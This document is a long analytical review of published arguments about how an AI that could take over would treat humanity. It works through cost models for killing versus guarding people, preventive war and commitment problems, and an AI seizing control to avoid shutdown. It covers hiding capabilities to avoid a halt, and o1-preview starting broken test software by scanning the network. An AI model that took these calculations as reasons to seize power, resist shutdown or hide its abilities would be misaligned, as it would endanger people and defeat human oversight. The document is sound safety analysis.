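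Humans may also get worse terms than Thompson's model suggests. In the model, humans who sell on credit do as well as those who can punish theft, and better than those who are taxed. But Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could pay villagers barely more than they would have had without trade. A single dominant AI would also have no competitors.

Human promises are another weak point. In the model, people deliver because the AI would otherwise seize the little they have, and delivering requires no extra effort. If the effort of making the zinc were worth 20 to them and the AI could seize only 10, they would do better to keep the advance and make nothing. The AI could threaten something worse than seizure, but a threat strong enough to make people deliver might also make them work without payment.

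### Training AI to be short-sighted

Some alignment researchers, including Joseph Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, have suggested that AI systems with only short-term interests would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that training AI systems to have such interests could backfire. A powerful AI that doesn't value the future has no reason to preserve the people who would produce for it. In the taxation model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 takes everything, and in the credit model it pays nobody in advance.

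Thompson's warning applies to an AI that is already strong enough to take what it wants. A short-sighted AI has little reason to spend years acquiring that strength, so training AIs to be short-sighted could make a takeover less likely while making people's treatment worse if one happened. The training would also help where machines yield more than taxed humans, because there a patient AI, unlike a short-sighted one, would remove people. The warning is a good reason not to treat short-sightedness as a safeguard for an AI that already has power, but a weak reason to prefer patient AIs in general.

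### Life under a ruler

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures together: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The displacement example adds another route, in which a patient AI has a better use for the land. Thompson also considers an AI whose industry harms people as a side effect. Thompson suggests that they might pay it to stop, since greater harm gives them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay, but that incentive doesn't give them anything the AI wants.

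Even where the argument holds, people could survive and still be treated badly. Thompson's rational autocrat takes part of what people make every year and gives nothing in return, and Thompson says enslavement fits naturally into the same framework. A human ruler leaves his subjects some of their income partly because he can't watch them all. An AI that could easily watch everyone might get more by force, as the Spanish did with forced labour in the Americas, and leave people only what they need to keep working.

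Thompson hopes that an AI might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people invest more when they trust that they can keep the proceeds. Olson doubts such promises from human autocrats because no court can enforce them against a ruler who can overrule every judge. He finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

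Olson also observes that autocrats rarely fall because their subjects suffer, and often fall in succession crises instead. An AI that never dies may be more patient than a king, but its subjects couldn't count on a succession crisis to end its rule.

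## Guarding against the weaker party or eliminating it

People who pay taxes to an AI can still harm it, so an AI that keeps them alive also has to guard against them. Guarding them is a yearly cost, while killing them is a one-time cost. If security were the only consideration, then at the 5% discount rate used earlier, killing them would be cheaper for the AI whenever it cost less than twenty times the yearly cost of security, counting the harm that gets past the guards.

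### A rival built by humans

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even if humans stood no chance against a superintelligence themselves, they could build another one that might threaten it. The AI could build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever people came up with, or it could monitor everyone and shut down each attempt while clever people tried to fool the monitors. Soares expects killing humans to be easier than either.

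Unlike the harm from sabotage, the harm from a rival grows with the AI. Losing one power station matters less to an AI that has ten times as many, but a rival could take a fraction of everything. Suppose people have a one in a thousand chance each year of building a rival that takes half of the AI's future output. At a 5% discount rate, all that future output is worth twenty years' production today, so half is worth ten. The expected harm each year is a thousandth of that, or 1% of a year's output. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, the expected harm is still 1% of its annual output. That share shrinks only if people become less likely to build a dangerous rival.

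One commenter under Soares's post argues that a superintelligence should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals than about a rival built by humans, because it is much better than humanity at building superintelligences. Another replies that it can have both problems at once. The first answers that a human-built rival would matter only if progress slowed soon after superintelligence, because otherwise the newcomer could never catch up. That seems right if the rival has to win, but it might be able to do a lot of damage without catching up.

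The AI could also take away the means of building a rival. One commenter thinks it would seize the advanced chips, and that fear of a rival would be a sufficient reason to kill people only in a very narrow range of cases. Another suggests destroying all human technology, since eight billion people without it couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon, but concedes that most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway. Seizing chips is much milder, but people could make more, so the AI would still have to guard against them by inspecting chip factories. That would be much easier than watching everyone.

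### What guards would cost

Another reply in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?* disputes Soares's view of monitoring. The commenter argues that several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body, and less than a trillionth of the AI society's resources. The guards could also look after people's homes and run local infrastructure. They would need no special technology, only more copies of the secure AI and robots that such a society would have everywhere.

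A rough calculation shows what this argument assumes. A human body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. If an AI guard were as efficient as a brain, three guards would use 60 watts, less than the person they watched. Three guards for each of eight billion people would use about half a terawatt. That is a few per cent of the roughly 20 terawatts humanity now uses, and about a thousandth of a trillionth of the sun's output.

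If each guard needed 1,000 watts, the total would be 24 terawatts, more than humanity uses today. An AI that had just taken over the Earth's existing power stations couldn't supply that much power. It would have to choose whom to watch, and it might choose wrongly. The commenter's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI society with efficient hardware and plenty of energy than for one that has recently taken over.

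Christiano claims more broadly in his own reply that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and still have much less than a one in a billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. He offers this as a judgement, without a calculation.

Guarding people may take few resources but still more than killing them, because killing also takes fewer resources as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose guarding everyone takes a trillionth of the AI's output each year. At a 5% discount rate, doing so forever is equivalent to giving up 20 trillionths of a year's output today. If killing everyone takes 10 trillionths, the AI saves 10 trillionths by doing it. Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, which would kill them even for a saving that small. Christiano doubts that a real AI would be so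 indifferent, so he and Soares could agree on all these figures and still disagree about the outcome.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025, scientists at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, studied the risk of human extinction from AI. They concluded that AI could cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They think even nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, one of the scientists, presented the case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, but he still takes the risk seriously and wants stronger safety measures.

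If RAND is right, elimination would take a large one-off effort, at least for an AI that isn't vastly more capable than people. But this conclusion is better evidence against extinction than against mass killing, because an AI that wants to prevent a rival doesn't have to kill everyone. Hunting down a few thousand survivors in remote places would take a lot of effort and make the AI hardly any safer, since they couldn't build a superintelligence.

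RAND's conclusion also applies less to an AI whose industry makes the planet uninhabitable as a by-product, because such an AI wouldn't need to search for survivors. And eliminating humans may be easy for an AI they can no longer oppose, though it is extremely difficult for one they still can.

### Getting rich within the law

Barnett starts from the same human weakness as Soares but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if people are slow, unintelligent and nearly useless compared with AIs, then AIs could easily kill them but would have almost no reason to, just as Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. AIs could become vastly richer than people by selling their work honestly on an open market, while avoiding the expense and danger of overthrowing governments. Barnett thinks powerful agents can usually do better by compromising with weaker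 ones than by fighting them. He allows that a single agent far more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs, might be an exception.

Suppose, for illustration, that AIs already own 95% of the world's wealth. Seizing the rest by force would destroy 2% of all wealth and carry a 4% risk of losing everything. If they used force, they would expect to end up with 96% of 98%, or about 94% of today's wealth, which is less than the 95% they already have. If the risk of losing everything fell to 1%, they would expect about 97%, and force would be the better option. As AIs grow richer lawfully, they have less to gain from violence, but a widening gap between AIs and humans also makes violence less risky. The argument that lawful enrichment discourages violence therefore holds only while the wealth left to seize shrinks at least as fast as the expected loss from seizing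 it.

Critics of Barnett's argument add that an AI might obey the law while it gathers power, then break the law once it can get away with it. Peaceful behaviour during the AI's rise would then be poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Barnett's strongest answer is that AIs would need property rights to protect them from each other. This assumes that there are several AIs.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. Keeping people content would take little if they wanted only material comfort, and an AI whose goal could be fully met would hardly benefit from hurting them. But if people also value being able to correct the AI, they stay above their pre-AI baseline only if the AI cares enough about them to accept correction. Guards make this worse, since their job is to stop people from interfering with the AI.

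### Harm as leverage

People's ability to do harm gives an AI a reason to guard or kill them, but it can also protect them. In Mohseni's model, people could keep the leverage they have from being able to damage the AI even after it stops needing what they supply.

Take an AI that is fully independent and doesn't care about people. With all the resources and no conflict, it produces κ, its capability. If bargaining fails, people destroy a fraction γ of that, and it is left with κ(1 − γ). If it gives people a share *x* and keeps the peace, it produces κ(1 − *x*). It prefers peace when κ(1 − *x*) > κ(1 − γ), which means *x* < γ. So the most it will give people is the fraction of its output that they could destroy. They stay above the baseline only if that is more than the restoring share, *x*_h:

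*x_h < γ*

Capability cancels out again, but here it has an indirect effect. If people can destroy a fixed amount of output, that amount is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's larger output.

| | Output people can destroy | Share they need | Shares that would keep them above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 25% | Between 25% and 30% |
| AI output grows tenfold, possible damage doesn't | 3% | 25% | None |
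| Needed share also falls tenfold | 3% | 2.5% | Between 2.5% and 3% |

In the second row, the AI would give people at most 3% of the resources. With the human productivity of 4 assumed earlier, that is a payoff of 0.11, compared with a baseline of 0.63. In the third row, people would have to live as well as before on a tenth of the share. That could happen if technology made resources ten times as productive for people, or if the AI grew by reaching ten times as much territory. Mohseni doubts that technology can keep raising productivity like this, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

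The two kinds of leverage add up. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.9, so it would lose 10% of its output without people, and suppose people could destroy another 20%. Neither figure alone reaches the 25% people need, but the total of 30% does, so a deal that keeps them above the baseline is possible. How much they get still depends on bargaining power.

If humans are protected by their ability to harm the AI, the AI has a reason to remove that ability. Mohseni observes that a relationship resting on the threat of harm alone isn't a mutualism, since the AI would do better without humans. A trading partner loses something if the other side disappears, but an AI that makes concessions to people only to stop them from attacking gains if they disappear, provided it can get rid of them without suffering the attack.

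People's ability to harm an AI protects them if they can use it only to retaliate after an attack, because it increases the AI's one-off loss from eliminating them. But if they might do the damage in peacetime, by accident or by building a rival, that ability endangers them by increasing the AI's yearly loss from coexistence.

How long the damage lasts also matters. In the second column of the first worked example, coexistence cost 52 in total and elimination 10, in units of 1% of the AI's yearly output. Retaliation that destroyed 30% of a single year's output would raise the cost of elimination to 40, still less than the 52 for coexistence. If the 30% loss were permanent, it would add 600 to the cost of elimination at a 5% discount rate, and coexistence would cost much less. Mohseni's one-period model can't distinguish a one-year loss from a permanent one.

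Mohseni recommends that people preserve their ability to harm AI's interests, because it is the only leverage they will have once AI can do without them. That is sensible, but some abilities would be better deterrents than others. A way to cut off the AI's power supply would be a good deterrent if it could survive a surprise attack. The ability to train another superintelligence would be a worse one, because an AI would have reason to fear it even if nobody planned to use it.

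### Danger at a middling gap

These arguments suggest that people may be in the most danger when the capability gap is intermediate. An AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity risks too much by attacking, while a vastly stronger one can make people harmless without hurting them. An AI between these extremes might be able to win a war but need a lot of resources to control the survivors.

In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI. The AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or killing them might be the only way to be sure they were harmless. He considers the security benefit of killing people negligible for a very powerful AI.

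The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a similar view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because without doing so they would find it harder to make success very likely. The killing could continue after a takeover if the AI held most of the power but humans still threatened it slightly.

The following invented figures count only security costs, again in units of 1% of the AI's yearly output. At a 5% discount rate, all its future output is worth 2,000 units, which it loses if an attack fails.

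| | Small gap | Middling gap | Very wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack fails | 80% | 2% | Almost none |
| Expected loss from failure | 1,600 | 40 | 0 |
| Cost of the attack itself | 100 | 20 | 0.01 |
| **One-off cost of elimination** | **1,700** | **60** | **0.01** |
| Yearly cost of guards and remaining harm | 20 | 5 | 0.001 |
| **Same cost for ever, at 5%** | **400** | **100** | **0.02** |
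| Saved by eliminating people | −1,300 | 40 | 0.01 |

At the small gap, the AI would lose far more by attacking people than by living with them. At the middle gap, killing them saves 40% of a year's output, which is a strong incentive. At the very wide gap, it saves almost nothing. A completely indifferent AI would still kill them for that small saving, but any small reason to spare people would be enough to change its choice. The claim that danger peaks at the middle gap therefore assumes that the AI has some such reason.

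It also assumes that security is the main motive for killing. If people occupied resources worth 3 a year to the AI, eliminating them would gain the AI another 60, whatever the capability gap. A very wide gap would then remain dangerous, because the AI could gain 60 at almost no risk. Redwood Research's notes attribute more of the extinction risk to industrial growth after a takeover than to the takeover itself, and making humans easier to guard against doesn't reduce that risk. Deaths during a takeover could therefore be highest at a middling gap, while the risk of extinction was higher at a wider one, particularly since a weaker AI would find it harder to reach the last survivors.

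An AI that could win at a moderate capability gap might wait until it could win easily. It would have to attack early only if waiting were dangerous, for example because people were about to shut it down or another AI was catching up. If the gap grew from small to very wide within a few weeks, there would be little time for anything to happen while it was moderate.

An AI could also attack too early by mistake. One commenter under Soares's post thinks that the first AI to try to kill humanity may well lack the ability. Greenblatt also expects some deaths from failed takeovers, and considers large death tolls more likely if many AIs are out of control, since one of them may find mass killing useful. The danger could then begin at a smaller capability gap than the table suggests, because some AI might misjudge its odds and attack when the risk isn't worth taking.

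Finally, the AI must already be able to do without people. Greenblatt notes that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while. An AI that still relied on human workers for chips and electricity would have a much stronger reason to hold back, even if it could easily win a war. The middling gap is most dangerous if AI stops needing people before it can guard them with little effort. Nobody knows whether that will happen. Robots that could run chip factories and power stations could probably also serve as guards, so the time between the two may be short.

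The case for a peak is based on reasoning about incentives, not direct evidence. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He and Christiano also make a narrower claim, that a weaker AI would have more reason to kill people during a takeover. This claim requires fewer assumptions, only that the AI is trying to take over and that people can still stop it.

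## Bargaining while the gap is growing

An AI that could beat humanity easily in ten years might beat it only narrowly today. Humans who expect this have a reason to attack now, even if the AI is behaving well, and an AI that expects the attack has a reason to strike first. The two can therefore end up at war over what the AI will be able to do later. Political scientists developed this reasoning to explain wars between states, and several writers have applied it to AI.

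### Why both sides usually lose by fighting

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon shows that because war is costly and risky, under very broad conditions there is some division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. He then asks why rational leaders would ever fail to agree on one.

Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 1 per period, and the winner of a war would keep all of them permanently. The AI would win with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The expected payoff from fighting is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period for the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for humans. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war. The width of this bargaining range always equals the sum of the two reductions, here 0.2.

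Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational parties might fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

Disagreement about who would win a war prevents a deal once it exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The AI might put its chance of winning at 0.8 while humans put it at 0.5. If each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, the AI wants at least 0.7 and humans want at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide. If each side would lose only 0.02, a disagreement of 5 percentage points would be enough to prevent a deal.

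Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) also list goods that the parties can't divide and the costs of peace as causes of war. For an AI, having to guard against humans would be a cost of peace. In the example, if guarding used up more than 0.2 per period and victory would make it unnecessary, there would be no division that both sides preferred to war.

### When power is about to shift

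A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. This is the commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides agree on the odds of winning.

Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. From the next period on, the AI would win a conflict with probability 0.95, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.02. It will then accept no less than 0.93 per period, so humans can expect at most 0.07, whatever the two sides agree today.

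Fighting now gives humans 0.3 per period, worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 in total. Under peace, they can get at most everything today and 0.07 per period afterwards, worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.07/(1 − 0.9) = 1.63.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 3 | 5 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 1.63 at most | 8.37 at least |
| Binding promise: 0.4 for humans, 0.6 for the AI | 4 | 6 |

Humans therefore fight, although a binding promise would leave both sides better off. The AI would be willing to make the promise and might intend to keep it, but nothing would stop it from demanding 0.93 once it was stronger.

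The war also depends on humans having a real chance of winning today. If that chance were below about 26%, instead of 40%, humans would do better to take everything the AI could offer now and accept the bad terms later. This fits the claim that danger peaks when the gap is moderate.

A slower shift can avoid the war. If the amount that humans could secure by fighting falls in four steps, from 0.30 to 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.07, the AI can keep the peace by giving humans about 84% of the resources at first, then 78%, 72% and 57%, and 7% from then on. Each of the first four shares makes up for the power humans are about to lose. But the whole series is worth only 3 to humans, the same as the war.

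In the sudden case, the AI would much prefer to wait, since peace is worth at least 8.37 to it and war only 5. But peace isn't available if humans are going to attack. If striking first would raise the AI's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, war would be worth 6 to it instead of 5, and it should strike if it thinks a human attack is more than about 70% likely. Humans who realize this have even more reason to attack soon.

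### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that commitment problems and disagreement about the odds of winning are especially likely between humans and AI. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger systems because bargaining models explain little about a party that can win with almost no losses.

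The odds of winning such a war would be hard to estimate, because there is no track record, the weapons would be new, and nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. The two sides could still reach a deal if they agreed on the odds, but Goldstein expects them to analyse the evidence differently, and both would have an incentive to bluff. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. In the example above, such people would demand at least 0.9, and the AI would fight rather than accept what was left.

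Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift in power. More data and computing have improved AI predictably, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI may speed up its own development. This evidence is about ability in general and, as he says of test scores, doesn't show how much a system's military chances have improved.

He also draws on studies of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia's rise. A fast shift is particularly dangerous because it leaves the declining side little time to build up its strength, find allies or negotiate a settlement.

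Sometimes an agreement would itself shift power between AI and humans. An AI that accepts an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise on such terms is unusually difficult, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power somewhat.

A war between humans and AI might also be hard to keep limited. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies reach that confidence through conspicuous limits that apply to both, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and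 their data centres may be inside human cities.

To address these causes, Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and perhaps a physical territory for AIs, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. A territory might help contain a war, but it would also give the AIs a base from which to grow stronger.

One commenter on the forum post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which introduces the paper, objects to treating humans and AIs as two unified parties. Goldstein answers that his argument needs only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. This answers the objection better for AIs than for humans, because a preventive attack requires people to act together, and companies and governments that profit from AI today may oppose it. Another commenter expects an AI disaster to be like a hurricane,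 which people can't negotiate with. If so, bargaining models don't apply.

### Confrontation as a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps each side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies this idea to an AI that humans might shut down.

The AI earns 1 per step while it runs, and humans shut it down with a fixed probability *h* at each step. It can instead seize control, which takes up one step, costs *C* and always succeeds. After that it earns 1 per step for ever. With discount factor *d*, it gains by seizing control if

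*C* < *d*/(1 − *d*) − 1/(1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

At *d* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, taking over is worth 99 before its cost and staying under human control is worth 50.25, so the AI would take over if the cost were less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. At *d* = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, that limit falls to 3.74. At *d* = 0.5, the AI wouldn't take over even at zero cost, however likely humans were to shut it down at the next step, because it would still lose a step's reward to secure a future it hardly values.

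Saklakov then lets humans respond. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, humans who know this will shut it down first, so no peace is stable. This conclusion is slightly too strong for an AI that is exactly indifferent, since it could just as well cooperate. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last, but each side may still attack if it expects the other to. Saklakov therefore concludes that humans must also be able to see that the AI is safe.

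The assumption that a takeover always succeeds makes fighting look better than it is. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, even a free takeover would need more than a 51% chance of success to be worth attempting in the first example. Saklakov also leaves out growth and notes that an AI whose chances improve with time might wait.

In this model, the AI takes over only to escape shutdown. If humans never shut it down, staying under their control would be worth 100 to it, compared with 99 for taking over. Humans have a commitment problem of their own, because they would want to keep the off switch even after promising not to use it. If the AI also wanted human land and energy, it would have a reason to take over even if that promise were binding.

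In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) discuss Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that fear could drive even two well-disposed sides to war. Totschnig concludes that humans should surrender first if the AI is likely enough to be cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic and think humans could build trust by showing over time that they are willing to cooperate. Surrender would remove the AI's reason to fear humans but would leave humans defenceless if they had misjudged the AI. Building trust is less drastic but takes time, and in the examples above the shift may leave only one period for it.

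### Halting the AI, and hiding from the halt

Mohseni considers a milder option than war, in which humans halt the AI's development after a first period and keep the current deal. If they let development continue, they bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the current one.

Halting development can waste a large gain. Suppose humans now get 0.4 out of a total of 1, and further development would triple the total. If the stronger AI would then leave them only 7% of the new total, or 0.21, they will halt development to keep their 0.4. A binding promise to give them 0.5 would have left both better off, with humans gaining 0.1 and the AI keeping 2.5 instead of 0.6.

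In Mohseni's computed example, humans make such wasteful halts in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power when the AI doesn't care about them. With care at 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because an AI that cares this much gives humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting it continue. The figure drops to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. The percentages depend on the chosen parameters, but moderate care doesn't necessarily solve the commitment problem.

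The model assumes that a halt always works and involves no loss. A real AI might resist, and halting it could then mean fighting the preventive war that humans had hoped to avoid.

A device that penalized breaking the deal could replace the missing promise. In the war example, humans would accept peace if they got everything today and at least 0.22 per period afterwards. They could get that much if the stronger AI lost at least 0.17 per period by fighting, instead of 0.02, for instance because an attack would trigger the destruction of things it needed. Mohseni warns that such a device has to keep working against a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. The terms also depend on who has the power when the two sides agree, so humans should build the device while they can still halt the AI.

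Humans also have to know when to halt. Mohseni shows that if they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI may have a reason to hide its abilities. It hides them if

*cost of hiding* < (1 − *chance of detection*) × *value of continuing*

If an AI gains 10 from continuing to run and loses 2 by hiding its capabilities, it does better by hiding them as long as humans detect the hiding less than 80% of the time. The same is true of an aligned AI that values continuing to run, so hiding isn't evidence of bad intentions. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are fairly rare. Otherwise, humans would stop trusting low scores and halt low-scoring AIs too.

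Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. This is evidence that models can hide abilities, but not that they do so to avoid a halt.

An AI that successfully hides its growing capabilities might prevent a preventive war, because humans wouldn't see the shift in power coming. But hiding would also make humans overestimate their chances in a conflict, and they might then reject the only terms the AI would accept. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt an AI's development on capability alone. For example, humans could let an AI that reveals its abilities continue under closer supervision, so that honesty wouldn't automatically end its development.

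### Rights to own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect conflict between humans and misaligned AIs by default and think existing law makes it more likely. To reduce this risk, they propose giving AIs the basic private rights that companies already have, including the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their aim is human safety, not the welfare of AIs.

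These rights would make many small trades possible over a long time. Neither side could gain much by cheating in a small trade, and whichever side cheated would lose all later trades. The courts would also help with the humans' own commitment problem. An AI that could keep what it earned would have less reason to fear humans and would lose more by fighting them.

Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 per period to an AI, and attacking them would bring a one-off gain of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, delaying the attack by one period reduces its value to the AI by 0.6. This is less than the AI gains from trading in that period, so it keeps trading. If its gain from trade later falls to 0.5, it attacks. This again gives humans who foresee it a reason to act early.

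The proposal therefore depends on AI continuing to need something from humans. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. As Mohseni notes, they exclude the most capable AIs from their proposal, since these may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law could still protect people from such an AI, which would depend on who enforced it.

Property rights could also speed up the shift in power, because an AI that owns its earnings can spend them on chips and energy. The rights might make peace more attractive today but bring forward the time when the AI no longer needs humans.

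### A peaceful settlement on bad terms

Barnett (2024), in a forum post titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, wrote that Salib and Goldstein's paper matched many of his own views on AI governance. He expects misaligned AIs to negotiate rather than fight, and sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war between humans and AI. He still thinks war is possible, and puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the economy this century.

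Goldstein disagrees with Barnett about the causes of war. An AI could settle some disputes about its strength by demonstrating it, but a demonstration might do harm, give away an advantage or prompt humans to stop the AI. The commitment problem is a stronger objection because it can arise even if neither side is mistaken. Barnett's expectation is most plausible if the shift in power is slow or if humans already have no realistic chance of winning a war.

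In the second case, a settlement could still be bad for humans, because an AI that doesn't care about them gives up no more than it would lose by fighting. After the shift in the war example, if humans would also lose 0.02 by fighting, any deal gives them between 3% and 7% of the resources. Both sides prefer such a deal to war, but it can leave humans far below their pre-AI baseline.

People could live well on such a share only if AI had made the total far larger. If the total stayed close to what the Earth supplies today, they would have to give up nearly all their land and energy.

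## What it costs to leave humans their resources

An AI with nothing to fear from people and no use for their work might still want the sunlight, land and minerals they live on. Leaving these to humans would mean giving up an estimated billionth or less of everything it could have. The dispute is about whether an AI would give up even that much.

### Death as a by-product

*But why would the AI kill us?* by Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Launching sooner would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant ones out of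 reach.

One objection is that the Earth holds almost nothing compared with what is available elsewhere. Even if Soares's figure were true of the planet's whole surface, the biosphere would contain less energy than the Sun gives off in half a millisecond. Soares replies that the AI can harvest the Sun and also burn the biosphere, which benefits it whenever burning yields more energy than it uses. If the AI takes only the Sun's energy, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth freezes and people die anyway.

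Christiano, commenting on the post, thinks it more plausible that an AI developing as fast as possible would ruin the Earth's climate with its industry and incidentally kill many people. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes, also expects everyone to die if AIs hold effectively all power and have no reason to keep people alive. These writers therefore agree on what a truly indifferent AI would do, but disagree about how likely an AI is to be that indifferent.

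### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues against the claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. The Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors and left a hole for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth doesn't lead him to give $77 to everyone who wants it.

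Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth doesn't explain why he would spend $77 on one particular thing, even if he does give some money away. If he gave at random, he could pay for only about two billion things at that price, and there are far more possible things than that. Similarly, abundant resources would make it easier for an AI to provide for people but wouldn't give it a reason to. An AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive, because all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 200,000 times as much.

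One commenter on the forum post *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepts that claim for superintelligences that don't care about humans. *On Eating the Sun* says that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. An AI needs mass and energy to make computers, so if it left the Sun alone, it would give up by far the largest supply nearby. If it left only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would still get nearly all of that supply.

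All this assumes an AI that tries to get as much as it can. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting one is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. He also thinks training AIs on harder problems makes them more tenacious. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a way to start the software itself and made it print the secret text the model was looking for.

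That test is good evidence of persistence on an assigned task but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for resources. Yudkowsky's other example, a chess engine that contests every pawn, has no use for anything outside the game. The commercial argument is stronger because, if developers keep building AIs, only one AI needs to have an insatiable goal, meaning one that more resources always serve.

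### A month's delay

Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, mostly because it could grow sooner. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's growth by closer to a month than a year. If progress were much faster, as MIRI expects but he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days, so the AI would give up even less by sparing people.

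Greenblatt's figures are similar. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would lose AIs well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach. As a rough check, suppose ten billion galaxies are reachable today and become unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years. A year's delay would then lose one galaxy, or a ten-billionth of the total, and a month's delay about a hundred-billionth. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, letting people keep the Sun forever would give up one star in a thousand billion billion, far less than a month's delay would lose.

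How much the AI gives up also depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks leaving the Earth undamaged would take more of the AI's resources than keeping people physically alive in shelters while it boils the oceans, though probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might take around a trillionth.

These estimates are guesses about industries nobody has seen, but even if they are too low by a factor of a thousand, leaving humans their resources would take at most a millionth of the AI's output. In the first worked example, the AI lost less by coexisting with humans than by eliminating them only if the resources they occupied were below 0.9% of its output, and these estimates are millions of times below that. A completely indifferent AI would still let people die as a by-product to save a billionth of its output.

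### When a little care is enough

An AI that cared slightly about human survival might well give up such a small share of its resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most human societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

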